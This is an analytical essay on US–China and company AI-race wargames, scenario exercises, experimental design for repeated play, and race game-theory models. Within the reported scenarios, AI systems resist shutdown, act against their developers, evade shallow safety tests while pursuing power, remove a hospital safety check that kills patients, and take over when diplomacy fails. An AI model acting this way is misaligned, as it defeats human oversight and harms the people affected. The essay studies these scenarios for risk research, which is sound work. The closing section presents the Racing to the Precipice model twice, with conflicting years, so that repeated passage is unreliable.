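The winning conditions determine how much second place is worth. It is worth very little in Intelligence Rising, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues call implicitly zero-sum, meaning that one team's gain is another's loss. In the example, China loses 10 points if it is behind. If it lost only 2, a theft attempt would gain it at most 0.8 points on average, and it would hire researchers instead, even if the company had done nothing to improve its security. After the online game with Alphabet, a player on the United States team wished for a version with a shared goal. That player had backed Alphabet's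 gamble on AGI because it seemed better than letting China win.

Even the limit of two policy actions, which the designers chose to make attention scarce, implies that a superpower can do no more in two years than a company can. They also designed the game so that companies race ahead and create problems unless governments act early. When governments in the game fail to keep up, it is partly because of these rules, so it is weak evidence that real governments would fail too.

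## What rival teams did in 43 recorded games

The largest published record of people playing rival AI developers comes from Intelligence Rising. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. The teams could have cooperated, shared their research or waited until they had a safe system, but they usually raced, and many games ended in attacks or broken promises.

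### Who played and how the facilitators drew their lessons

Five of the games, with 20 to 60 participants each, took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. Existing groups arranged to play the other 38. Seven of these were for university courses, seven for think tanks or non-profit groups, four for AI companies and two for insurers. Most of the rest were for students, academics or people on other training courses.

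In at least 25 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. The UK hosted 21 games and the United States seven, but none of the in-person games took place in China. The findings about China therefore describe how mostly Western players imagined it. Twenty-seven of the 43 games took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so most players had not yet seen companies rush to release competing chatbots.

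Between them, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher ran all the games. After each one, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form about the main events and the importance of 11 themes, such as espionage and military threats. They filled it in for 17 games, or 40%, and wrote reports for clients on about a quarter. Alexander Saeri, who hadn't run any games, then gave each facilitator a reminder based on their own forms. The three facilitators wrote down their lessons separately, then sorted them into groups together.

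For many of the 26 games without a form, they had only their memories, in some cases from nearly four years earlier. Most of the findings use phrases like "almost always" or "in quite a few games" instead of numbers. Counting events in the 17 forms would have helped a little. If 12 of them had recorded a military attack, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all games with an attack would run from 44% to 90%. That interval assumes the facilitators were no more likely to fill in the form after a dramatic game.

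### Companies race and leave safety until last

When teams published all their research, the technology companies almost always raced. A published breakthrough let every company attempt the next technology, so the company that made it couldn't slow down. Companies used their actions to recruit researchers or poach them from competitors, and chose projects that would let them do more research later. Unlike the company in the invented theft example, they had a reason to pursue breakthroughs they would have to publish, because a breakthrough could also bring them more researchers.

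Governments usually joined the race through companies, with funding, contracts or partnerships. In a large minority of games they competed directly, often after nationalising a company because the companies were ahead in research.

The companies also spent a good deal of time telling governments, sometimes including the other side's, how important AI safety was, while putting most of their own researchers on making AI more capable. They weren't necessarily insincere, since safety work uses up researchers in the game and a company gains if a government pays for it or if all its competitors have to do it too. As the companies got close to AGI or comprehensive AI services, the two technologies at the top of the game's technology tree, they hurriedly assigned researchers to whatever safety work was missing.

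Then they deployed. The facilitators gave the deploying team an explicit chance to wait in almost every game, and no team ever delayed because of imminent safety concerns. This finding depends less on memory than the others, since a facilitator would probably remember the one team that waited. (If 40 independent games had offered the choice, a record of no delays would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 7%.)

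The winning conditions may explain much of this. Suppose a team's system has a 4/6 chance of being safe if deployed now and a 5/6 chance if the team waits one turn. The rival has a probability s of finishing during that turn, with a system that has a 4/6 chance of being safe. If the team only cares about winning, waiting gives it a (1 − s) × 5/6 chance of success, which is better than 4/6 only if s is below 20%. If it would be just as happy for the rival to build a safe system, waiting gives a (1 − s) × 5/6 + s × 4/6 chance of a good result, which is better than 4/6 for any s below 100%. A team can therefore understand the danger and still deploy, because it counts a safe victory for its rival as a loss.

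In one online game, China had already beaten its rivals when it began work on comprehensive AI services. It chose to spend years checking the system before deploying it fully, and it had little to lose by waiting because no rival was left to overtake it.

Teams also often reached this decision on the last turn. The facilitator described the result of a bad deployment, but the players did not have to deal with it as a real company would.

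### National blocs

The four teams tended to become two blocs. China and its technology company effectively acted as one. Their players spent most turns at the same table planning actions together, even though the facilitators had presented them as separate teams. The US government had to work harder to form a bloc, and often spent the early turns trying to persuade American companies to join it.

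US companies usually wanted something in return, such as lighter regulation. In quite a few games they agreed to develop autonomous weapons in exchange for government resources, sometimes in secret. By the middle of a game, the government and the companies often had a joint organisation for safety or research. Even then, the companies tended to keep the final decision on whether to deploy, and they acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did.

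Part of the difference arose because the facilitators' rulings made nationalisation easier for China. Players may also have seen Chinese companies simply as arms of the state. Either way, a designer would learn little from these games about competition between Chinese developers.

### Theft and attacks by the runner-up

Theft was one of the most common events in the games. Early on, teams stole or sabotaged research. Later, a bloc that led in cyber power often trailed in research and could steal what it lacked. Players who had spent hours building a lead often found out near the end that they had lost it because they hadn't secured their systems.

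In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacked to stop the leader from finishing AGI. The facilitators think the runner-up feels justified because the leader's AGI could threaten its survival and no treaty guarantees its independence afterwards. It sees an attack as risky, but thinks it could lose permanently if it does nothing. The facilitators frequently saw strong safety efforts fail because the state that was behind started a conflict to avoid living under its rival's values.

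These attacks were sometimes military, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons. The facilitators say that military conflict never improved the ending. Teams lost data centres, researchers and safety work, and everyone left had a reason to deploy hastily. In about a third of the most recent games, competition for chips led China to invade Taiwan and take over its chip factories, which set Western companies back but didn't stop AI progress.

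By the fourth turn, global stability had typically fallen from 7 to 2 or 3 on the ten-point scale. Unaddressed harmful AI products and hostile actions between the United States and China caused much of the fall. By the time a state in second place decided whether to attack, the world was therefore often already close to collapse.

### Shared finishes and broken treaties

Often, more than one team reached AGI or comprehensive AI services on the final turn. Causes included a published breakthrough that several companies could use and a last-minute theft. In some games the facilitator introduced the breakthrough as an independent discovery, so the facilitator, not the players, caused at least some of these ties. Ties made a bad ending more likely because a good ending required every team's system to be safe.

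Only a few games had an agreement to slow down or to develop the final technology jointly. States more often began negotiating near the end, when they had little time, and usually failed to find terms that suited both. When they signed a hurried agreement, defections often followed, and some games went from a treaty to open conflict within minutes.

At least one party usually defected, typically one with many researchers. This can happen even if most parties are honest. If a treaty has four parties and each has an 84% chance of keeping it, independently of the others, at least one will defect about half the time (1 − 0.84⁴). The facilitators' secret defection checks may also have encouraged some of the cheating.

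Players rarely prioritised audits of AI companies, although audits would have made secret research harder. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think a good outcome is most likely when states recognise the problem early, build trust over years and include strong verification in their treaties. They also came to think that an agreement needs to guarantee the survival of both democratic and non-democratic governments, because otherwise the state that is behind still has its reason to attack.

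### Findings that go against expectation

Players portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States. The Chinese team assigned researchers to safety work, or had its company do so, and raised the subject with American companies. When China won, the risk from the AI itself was often as low as the players could make it. The facilitators live in the UK and the United States and describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values. Over the years, they became more accepting of the idea that China might win, especially with an agreement protecting Western states.

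This probably has more to do with the game than with the real Chinese government. China's players could direct their company and never faced an election, while the US team had one every two turns. US players spent some turns trying to get re-elected, and when a Republican president replaced a Democrat, other teams could no longer rely on earlier agreements. Many players also cared about AI safety themselves, and knowing little about a role left them more room to act on their own views. A careful China team could still be aggressive, and some of its attacks came when American companies were ignoring safety.

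The facilitators also found that a state building up military power could be less destabilising than one building up cyber power, because rivals could see the military build-up and respond to it, while cyber power could grow in secret until its owner used it.

In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety, sometimes starting halfway through. This helped but didn't guarantee a good ending. The facilitators suspect that some of these teams were expressing their players' own views, and that others wanted the soft power that comes with a good reputation.

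### How much came from the designers

The same people designed these games, ran them, ruled on the players' moves and wrote up the results. Their rulings could reinforce their beliefs. For example, a facilitator who has let ten thefts succeed may become more convinced that theft works, and rule accordingly in the next game. The three facilitators also compared notes between games, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

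The games' rules or rulings could partly explain most of the main findings, but there are also reasons to expect similar behaviour from real rivals.

| What players did | What in the game encouraged it | Why real rivals might do it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Companies raced | Advances could bring more researchers, and companies pulled ahead unless governments acted early | Developers compete for the same staff, customers and investors |
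| Nobody delayed deployment | Second place was worth very little, and the event was about to end | A developer may think its rival's system would be less safe |
| The runner-up attacked | Teams had military and cyber power and few turns left to use it | A government may see a rival's AGI as a threat to its survival |
| Parties broke treaties | The facilitator offered each party a secret chance to cheat | Secret research is hard to detect |
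| China and its company acted as one | Facilitators made nationalisation easier in China | The Chinese state has more control over its companies |

The rules do less to explain why the companies often promoted safety to others while putting it off themselves. No rule called for lobbying governments, but players repeatedly came up with that strategy.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge many of these problems. They note that the facilitators were similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, that the players tended to be young, well educated and affluent, and that the designers pushed the story in particular directions, both deliberately and unintentionally. They would like other teams, including teams in other parts of the world, to design and run their own games so that people can compare the results.

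In 2019 the game's designers made AI progress in the game faster than they expected it to be in reality, partly so that players would take rapid change seriously. By 2024 they thought the game's pace had been more accurate than their own forecasts. That supports the game's technology tree, but it isn't evidence about whether rivals will attack each other or keep treaties.

### The objection that race games produce races

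Intelligence Rising puts AGI at the top of a chart and rewards the team that reaches it first. Players who race may therefore just be responding to the game's incentives. On this view, 43 games are no better evidence than one, because they all started from the same assumption.

The mistake could also do harm outside the game, because an official who has spent an afternoon watching a team playing China steal an American model may go back to work more convinced that the real China will do the same. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) discusses the risks of describing AI development as a race, as well as those of an actual race. These include developers cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. The paper also explores ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

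Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite the paper, which warns about race rhetoric. Oddly, they also take from it Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI will rule the world, and they recommend that decision-makers keep the remark in mind.

In a later passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further, arguing that the US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important ways still is one. He reasons that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the strongest versions of the race story come almost entirely from the West. In his view, the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

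In 2026, Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors traced how the US technology industry had promoted the story of a race with China, and one of the co-authors set out the evidence in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national plan for AI, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. The Chinese government also hasn't made a concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would require. Some heads of Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI, but their companies invest far less in it than their American competitors do.

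Some people gain from the story whether or not it's true. When California considered a law in 2024 that would have required safety tests for powerful models, a campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the law would let China take the lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a wider pattern of officials and companies citing national security to argue against regulation.

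The story of a race could also help bring one about. In 2025 the US government published a plan that began by declaring a race for global dominance in AI. Transformer reports that a participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the plan had made things harder for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it.

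The Chinese team in Intelligence Rising may therefore have the wrong goal. A government that mainly wants AI in its factories and hospitals has less reason to rush to AGI than a team that wins by building it. Limiting the game to two states adds to the problem. He and Heeks (2025) point out in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* that a two-sided picture may misrepresent how AI capabilities are spread around the world, and call for more research on third countries.

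### What the defenders of the game can reply

The objection is much weaker for companies than for countries. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that American companies are racing each other, so a game in which companies race has a realistic starting point. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) thinks there are two real races, one between a handful of companies and another between two superpowers, with only money and physical limits to hold them back. If he is right, the game's starting point is reasonable for China too.

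Although the games started as a race, the rules allowed teams to sign treaties, share research and wait before deploying. Most teams didn't pause, but some did before reaching the last level of the technology tree, and the facilitators say those pauses often led to better endings.

These players were not unusually keen on racing either. Many came from groups that worry about AI risk, and some would have loved to negotiate a treaty. Most of the games also took place before ChatGPT set off the rush to release competing models. People who worry about AI may expect companies to behave badly and play them that way, but if they did, they had to ignore their own advice on the final turn of every game.

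An experiment by a different team supports this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people recruited online played companies competing in pairs to develop a technology. In each round, both chose safe or unsafe development at the same time, after seeing each other's last move, progress and accumulated risk. The experimenters set the maximum risk of a setback at 10%, 60% or 90%. Falling behind led players to choose unsafe development. No facilitator interpreted their moves, so the result can't come from one person's rulings. But this game was also designed as a race, so it shows how people behave when they are losing a race, not whether they would have started one.

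The evidence therefore better supports the claim that if developers are already racing and second place is worth little, players tend to neglect safety even when they know the danger. More runs of the same game wouldn't show whether the Chinese government is in such a race. A new team could instead base China's role brief on the AI+ Initiative, with points for spreading AI through the economy and none for reaching AGI first. In that game, China might still attack an American company that was about to reach AGI, because it would have the same reason to fear the result.

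## Changing the rival and running the exercise again

To settle the argument, the organisers would have to run the game with both China's old brief and a rewritten one, keep everything else the same, and compare the results. If they ran only the new brief, nobody would know what the same players would have done with the old one. If China attacked just as often with either brief, its position in the race would be the likely cause. If the attacks mostly stopped with the new brief, the goals in the old one were probably the cause.

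The AI Futures Project has come close to this twice, with a pair of live games and a pair of written scenarios.

### A careful United States and a careful China

One participant played in two versions of the AI Futures exercise. In the American version, the US government was much more competent, and more worried about an AI catastrophe, than the organisers expect the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the Chinese version, China's government was the worried and competent one. It considered both human extinction and American dominance of AI unacceptable, but the US government and the leading US company didn't share its fear of an AI takeover, and the AIs won easily.

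The participant attributed the difference to what each side would get if talks failed. The United States had far more compute and would probably win the race, at some risk of an AI takeover, while China would probably lose. So when the United States proposed a pause, China was happy to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. When China proposed one, it had nothing to offer the United States, which was ahead and wasn't worried. Even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support China's proposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

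A made-up example shows why it matters so much which government is worried. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 points, losing is worth nothing, and the United States has a 90% chance of winning. A worried government thinks there is a 40% chance that AI takes over and nobody wins, while an unworried one ignores that possibility. A joint pause removes the danger, but the delay reduces the prize to 90 points, which the two countries divide. Each will accept a deal only if it gets at least what it expects from racing, which for a worried United States is 0.9 × 0.6 × 100 = 54 points.

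| Who is worried | Least the US accepts | Least China accepts | Left over from 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90 | 10 | −10 |
| Only China | 90 | 6 | −6 |
| Only the United States | 54 | 10 | 26 |
| Both | 54 | 6 | 30 |

A deal is possible only if the last column isn't negative, and in this example that depends entirely on whether the United States is worried. The same fear takes 36 points off what the United States will accept but only 4 off what China will, because China already expects to lose.

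This suggests that a careful China might gain more from convincing Washington of the danger than from trying to catch up in compute. If the United States put the risk of a takeover at only 7%, it would accept about 84 points, which leaves just enough for a worried China.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thought China could have played more aggressively. One suggestion for a rematch was for China to push harder for a deal early on. China would have to move quickly, because the game starts only about nine months before superintelligence. In the example, if China could credibly threaten to cut the American chance of winning to 70%, the United States would accept 70 points and China would want 18, so a deal would be barely possible. But such a threat could also start a war.

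The bargaining explanation is plausible, but two games can't confirm it. In the second game, the United States was less careful than in the first and China was more careful, so nobody can tell from this pair whether a careful China helped at all. To find out, the organisers would have to compare the second game with one in which neither government was unusually careful.

The AI may also have differed between versions, since its player draws its goals at random. In the Chinese version, it wanted power but kept to some ethical limits. The American companies missed this because their safety tests mainly checked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided. It was also very persuasive and took advantage of every conflict between humans. With a friendlier AI, the same failed diplomacy might have ended well.

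### Three American companies instead of one

In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, OpenBrain starts 2027 only a month ahead of NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. The table compares this scenario with the ending of *AI 2027* in which the United States slows down.

| | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Three close companies |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest US competitors at the start | 3 to 9 months behind | 1 month behind |
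| Mergers | The government gives OpenBrain the compute of the trailing companies | NeuroMorph joins Elaris, and the government then sells Elaris most of OpenBrain's compute |
| Share of compute spent on safety | 3% at OpenBrain | 3% at OpenBrain, 7% at Elaris, 4% and then 9% at NeuroMorph, and finally 20% at the merged company |
| Response to OpenBrain's untrustworthy model | A committee of company and government officials decides to slow down | The president orders OpenBrain to shut the model down |

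As OpenBrain pulls ahead, the heads of NeuroMorph and Elaris privately discuss merging to reach superintelligence first. They merge in October, after a whistleblower leaks evidence that OpenBrain's model is working against the company. NeuroMorph's shareholders get 40% of the new company. In November, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to move most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris. The leader therefore loses resources to its competitors, whereas in *AI 2027* it absorbs theirs.

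Competition also leads the companies to release their models earlier. One of NeuroMorph's models removes a safety check from hospital software, and four patients die. NeuroMorph then more than doubles the share of its compute devoted to safety. Congress requires the companies to give their models to the Department of Energy for testing and sets aside $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI.

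When the evidence against OpenBrain's model leaks, the president orders that model and Elaris's to test each other. The results are ambiguous, but the president shuts OpenBrain's model down anyway, despite the risk of losing the race to China. This decision is easier because the country still has Elaris's model, and a government with only one leading developer would have to give up much more.

The closer competition isn't the only possible cause of these differences, because the scenario changes a second main variable. OpenBrain's model resists being shut down here, whereas in *AI 2027* it gives in. The scenario also makes several smaller changes: AI is slightly easier to align with its developers' intended goals, the US government is somewhat more competent, and AI is better at persuading people. The scenario keeps only the timing the same, to avoid complicating the comparison further.

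The increase to 20%, for example, depends on the government stepping in and on Elaris having a model it can trust. The scenario's main author, named only as Steven, is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team and says this is part of the reason Elaris succeeds. Steven also gave little weight to the pressure to cut corners, because OpenBrain was already spending only 3% on safety in *AI 2027*. Steven thinks competition matters more because it leads to earlier releases, which alert the public, and to a wider variety of models.

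Variety can help or hurt. If each company has a 30% chance of building a trustworthy model, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 30% with one company to 66% with three. But the chance that at least one fails also rises, from 70% to 97%. Which matters more depends on whether a trustworthy model can protect people from an untrustworthy one.

The ending turned out much like the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, with an international treaty that new AI systems help to enforce. Steven had tried two other endings, ran into problems with both, and didn't know whether the similarity came from a lack of imagination or from something real. The similarity would be better evidence if the two scenarios had been written independently, but the new one borrowed the idea of an AI that enforces the treaty from *AI 2027*, and the *AI 2027* team advised on it. Kokotajlo thought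 the move from upheaval to a grand treaty was a bit too fast and optimistic, but took it seriously because such things happen quite often in the project's exercises.

The AI Futures Project could separate its two main changes by writing one more scenario, with three closely matched companies and a model that gives in. If the mergers and the extra safety spending still happened, competition would be enough to explain them, at least in the writers' opinion.

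A reader commenting on the scenario proposed another variation, using real companies and writing a version with each one in the lead, since they have behaved differently. Five companies would require five scenarios, or 20 if second place also matters. Nobody is likely to write 20 careful scenarios, but a live game could use a short brief for each leader and keep everything else the same.

### Keeping everything else the same

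*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) distinguishes exploratory wargames from ones that people play many times to support conclusions about cause and effect. Most AI exercises are exploratory. One session can be enough to discover a move nobody had considered, but finding out whether a different rival changes the result takes an experiment with repeated play.

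Wargamers rarely meet that standard. In their War on the Rocks article *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) reviewed wargames described as analytic. In most of them, the researchers hadn't adequately checked whether their results could be due to chance, allowed for bias, or run enough sessions under normal conditions for comparison. League and Dawson blame limited resources, but point out that other sciences wouldn't accept such small, uncontrolled experiments.

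The organisers could use the following procedure to test whether a China that mainly wants AI in its factories attacks less than one that wants to reach AGI first.

1. Write two briefs for China that differ only in its goals. It has the same compute, the same spies and the same gap to the leader in both.
2. Prepare one starting position and one set of injects for every session.
3. Decide what to count, such as whether China attacks an American company before the end of turn three.
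4. Assign players to sessions and roles at random.
5. Run the sessions with each brief in a mixed order, and have someone who hasn't seen the briefs judge the written record.

Organisers can easily change more than they intend in the first step. A brief about factories might also describe China's leaders as patient, or leave out the paragraph on military options to save space. If attacks then became rarer, the organisers couldn't tell which change was responsible. They should compare the two briefs and be able to explain every difference.

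Dice can also make two sessions differ. If China's attempted theft succeeds in one session and fails in the other, everything that follows may change for reasons that have nothing to do with the brief. The organisers can reduce this problem by rolling the dice beforehand and using the same list of numbers in both sessions, so that China's first theft attempt gets the same roll in each. They should also set the AI's goals beforehand and keep them the same in both sessions, which would have made the two AI Futures games easier to compare.

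Organisers have to choose what to count before the first session because a game produces so many events. If they test ten unrelated outcomes, such as attacks, thefts and treaties, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one apparent effect even when the briefs make no difference (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

#### Assigning the players

If players choose their own sessions, the people who sign up for one afternoon may all be colleagues from the same safety organisation. Random assignment stops any particular kind of player from systematically ending up with one brief, though the two groups may still differ. With few players, the organisers should first sort them by background. If four of the 24 participants know China well, two of them should be randomly assigned to each brief.

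A group that plays with both briefs learns from the first session, and may attack earlier in the second just because it now knows that attacks work. Half the groups should therefore start with the factory brief and half with the AGI brief.

Random assignment doesn't remove a bias that all the players share. If they all believe that Chinese leaders are ruthless, they may play both briefs ruthlessly, and a hundred sessions will show no difference between the briefs. War on the Rocks similarly says that players' backgrounds create biases that organisers find hard to measure or control. The remedy is to recruit different people, ideally including some from China, and check whether they respond to the change of brief in the same way.

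Organisers should also record what each team thinks the other side is doing. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) describes a closed-door simulation of a crisis between the two countries. The American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. Someone who looked only at the moves in such a game might conclude that the Chinese team had been briefed to act aggressively. Organisers could avoid that mistake by giving each team two minutes after every turn to write down what it thinks its rival just did and why.

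### How many sessions are enough

Suppose the organisers run ten sessions with each brief, and seven end badly with the AGI brief but only three with the factory brief. Even a gap this large could easily be luck.

Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, shows how easily chance could produce this result. Ten of the 20 sessions ended badly. If the brief made no difference, those ten could have been any ten of the 20, and there are 184,756 ways to choose them. The next step is to count the ways that put at least seven of the bad endings in sessions that used the AGI brief.

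| Bad endings, AGI brief | Bad endings, factory brief | Ways it can happen |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 120 × 120 = 14,400 |
| 8 | 2 | 45 × 45 = 2,025 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 × 10 = 100 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 × 1 = 1 |

These add up to 16,526. The gap could also have gone the other way, with at least seven bad endings for the factory brief, so the total doubles to 33,052. Dividing by 184,756 gives a p-value of about 0.18. If the briefs made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up in about 18% of such experiments. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05. With ten sessions each, eight bad endings against two would meet that standard, with a p-value of 0.023.

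An experiment this small misses most real effects, so the organisers shouldn't conclude that the briefs don't matter. Even if the true rates of bad endings were 70% and 30%, ten sessions with each brief would produce a p-value below 0.05 only about a quarter of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, they would need around 28 sessions with each brief, or more than 100 with each if the true rates were 60% and 40%.

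RAND split its 26 games about economic disruption between two scenarios, which makes 13 each if the split was even. So even a well-funded series may have only half the sessions it needs to detect a very large effect, and most organisers run far fewer games than RAND.

Shorter games are the most practical way to get more sessions. To study a pause, organisers can describe the history on one page, start when the leader proposes the pause, and stop two turns later. Small teams help too. RAND's Breakwater, from April 2026, is a game for two players. With 24 people, organisers could run 12 games of that size at once, compared with one or two games of a typical AI exercise. However, short, small games leave out arguments within a government and slow processes like building trust.

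Four games played by the same pair of players give less information than four games played by separate pairs, because the same players bring the same habits to each game. Results from separate pairs are independent, or nearly so, if the players haven't discussed the game. Statisticians correct for repeated play by dividing the number of games by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of games per group and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 to 1. If ten groups play four games each and ρ is 0.3, their 40 games give about as much information as 21 independent ones.

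Language models can play hundreds of games in a day, but as Panda and Reddie point out, the results are data about the models and not about people.

#### Testing two changes with the same sessions

Organisers can change one thing at a time and still test several changes in a single experiment. The two AI Futures games left open whether a careful government helps and, if so, which one. Answering that takes four versions of the game. Suppose the organisers ran ten sessions of each and got these results.

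| Bad endings out of 10 | Ordinary China | Careful China |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary United States | 7 | 6 |
| Careful United States | 3 | 2 |

Only one government changes within each row or column, but all 40 sessions help to answer both questions. With an ordinary United States, 13 of 20 sessions ended badly, compared with 5 of 20 with a careful one (p ≈ 0.025). With an ordinary China, 10 of 20 ended badly, compared with 8 of 20 with a careful one, a difference that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.75).

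This works well if the two effects add up. It is less reliable if a careful China makes a difference only when the United States is careful too, as it might if a treaty needs both countries to agree. The organisers would then have to look at each version separately, with only ten sessions of each, and the small number of sessions would again be a problem.

The AI Futures participant's two games correspond to the bottom left and top right of this table. In these invented results, three games in ten end badly when only the United States is careful, and six in ten when only China is. China's caution helped slightly in both rows, but someone comparing only those two numbers might think it had made things worse.

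### Testing a policy against several rivals

Once an exercise can accommodate different rivals, organisers can use it to look for a policy that works against all of them. For example, a US government might consider letting American companies continue, having them pause alone, or proposing a joint pause with inspections. The exercise could test each policy against three versions of China, the rival.

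- **The follower** pauses if the United States does, and keeps its agreements. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries.
- **The exploiter** keeps working during any pause and cheats on agreements if it can. A model from RAND gives some support to this version, since it finds that incentives favour speeding up until the two countries have ways to coordinate.
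- **The saboteur** attacks American AI projects when it fears falling too far behind. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant result in a model where the countries make their choice only once.

The saboteur needs the most detailed brief. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that great powers could deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt, which they called "mutual assured AI malfunction". Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the threat is credible, arguing that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without nuclear weapons, that there is no obvious point at which to attack, and that neither would know the other's progress well enough to justify a war.

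A brief for the saboteur should therefore specify which sites China can reach, what its spies know, and how large the American lead must be before it acts. If the player's only instruction is to stop the United States, every session will probably include an attack.

Suppose the organisers run each policy against each version of China and score the endings from 0 (a catastrophe) to 100 (a safe result acceptable to everyone). The average scores below are invented.

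| Policy | Follower | Exploiter | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Pause alone | 80 | 20 | 45 |
| Propose a joint pause with inspections | 75 | 35 | 30 |

Pausing alone works best against the follower, which joins in at once, and against the saboteur, which has less reason to attack, but it gives the exploiter the lead. A joint pause takes time to negotiate, so it scores a few points lower against the follower. Inspectors soon catch the exploiter, and the United States resumes work with little time lost. But the saboteur attacks during the talks or uses the inspections to locate the data centres.

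One way to compare the policies is by regret, which is how much worse a policy scores than the best policy against the same version of the rival. Against the follower, continuing scores 40 and the best policy scores 80, so continuing has a regret of 40.

| Policy | Follower | Exploiter | Saboteur | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 40 | 0 | 35 | 40 |
| Pause alone | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
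| Propose a joint pause with inspections | 5 | 5 | 15 | 15 |

The joint pause has the smallest maximum regret even though it isn't the best policy against any version of China. A government that couldn't tell which China it was facing might choose it for that reason. An exercise with only one scripted rival could never support that choice, because some other policy would always have done better against that rival.

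Minimising regret ignores how likely each version is. If a government thinks the three are equally likely, pausing alone has the highest average score, 48.3, compared with 46.7 for the joint pause and 30 for continuing. Pausing alone stays best while the chance of facing an exploiter is below 40%, if the other two versions share the remaining probability equally. Between 40% and about 85% the joint pause is best, and above that continuing is best. So two officials who agree on every score in the table can still support different policies if they disagree about how likely each version of China is. They can also see how far one of their estimates would have to move for them to support the same policy.

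The scores matter just as much. If inspections helped the saboteur more, so that the joint pause scored 20 against it instead of 30, the joint pause's largest regret would rise to 25 and pausing alone would become the better choice. The government could also try to change the score before offering talks. Mazarr recommends spreading out and hardening data centres so that an attack achieves less. If that raised the joint pause's score against the saboteur to 40 and left the best score in that column at 45, the joint pause's largest regret would fall to 5.

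Even 90 real sessions, ten for each of the nine combinations, would give only rough estimates of these scores. If the scores within a combination have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average of ten sessions has a standard error of about 8 points, and the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 11. The organisers could be fairly confident that continuing is a bad choice against the follower, where it trails by 40 points. They couldn't tell whether pausing alone or a joint pause has the smaller maximum regret, since the two differ by only 5 points.

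## Game theory models of rival developers

Exercise designers write the behaviour of the follower, the exploiter and the saboteur into their briefs. In a formal model, the modeller specifies only what each side wants, knows and can do, and then works out how it would behave. The answer is usually a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no side could do better by changing only its own choice. If a rival in the model cheats, readers can trace the cheating to a particular number and argue about whether that number is right, whereas a person who cheats in an exercise may not be able to explain why.

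### Capability, safety and enmity

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. (This is Stuart Armstrong, not the forecasting researcher who studied role-play.) The model has three main quantities:

- **Capability (c)** is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ.
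- **Safety (s)** is the level of precautions a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety).
- **Enmity (e)** is how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

"Racing to the Precipice" (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models AI development as a race between teams. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety precautions s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's does, and 0 after a disaster, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When μ is small, the teams are close in capability, and a team can win by taking fewer precautions than its rivals.

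In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the higher chance of winning raises the team's expected payoff by εes/μ. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en).

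Safety falls as the number of teams grows, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose from making its own AI riskier, but gains just as much from getting ahead.

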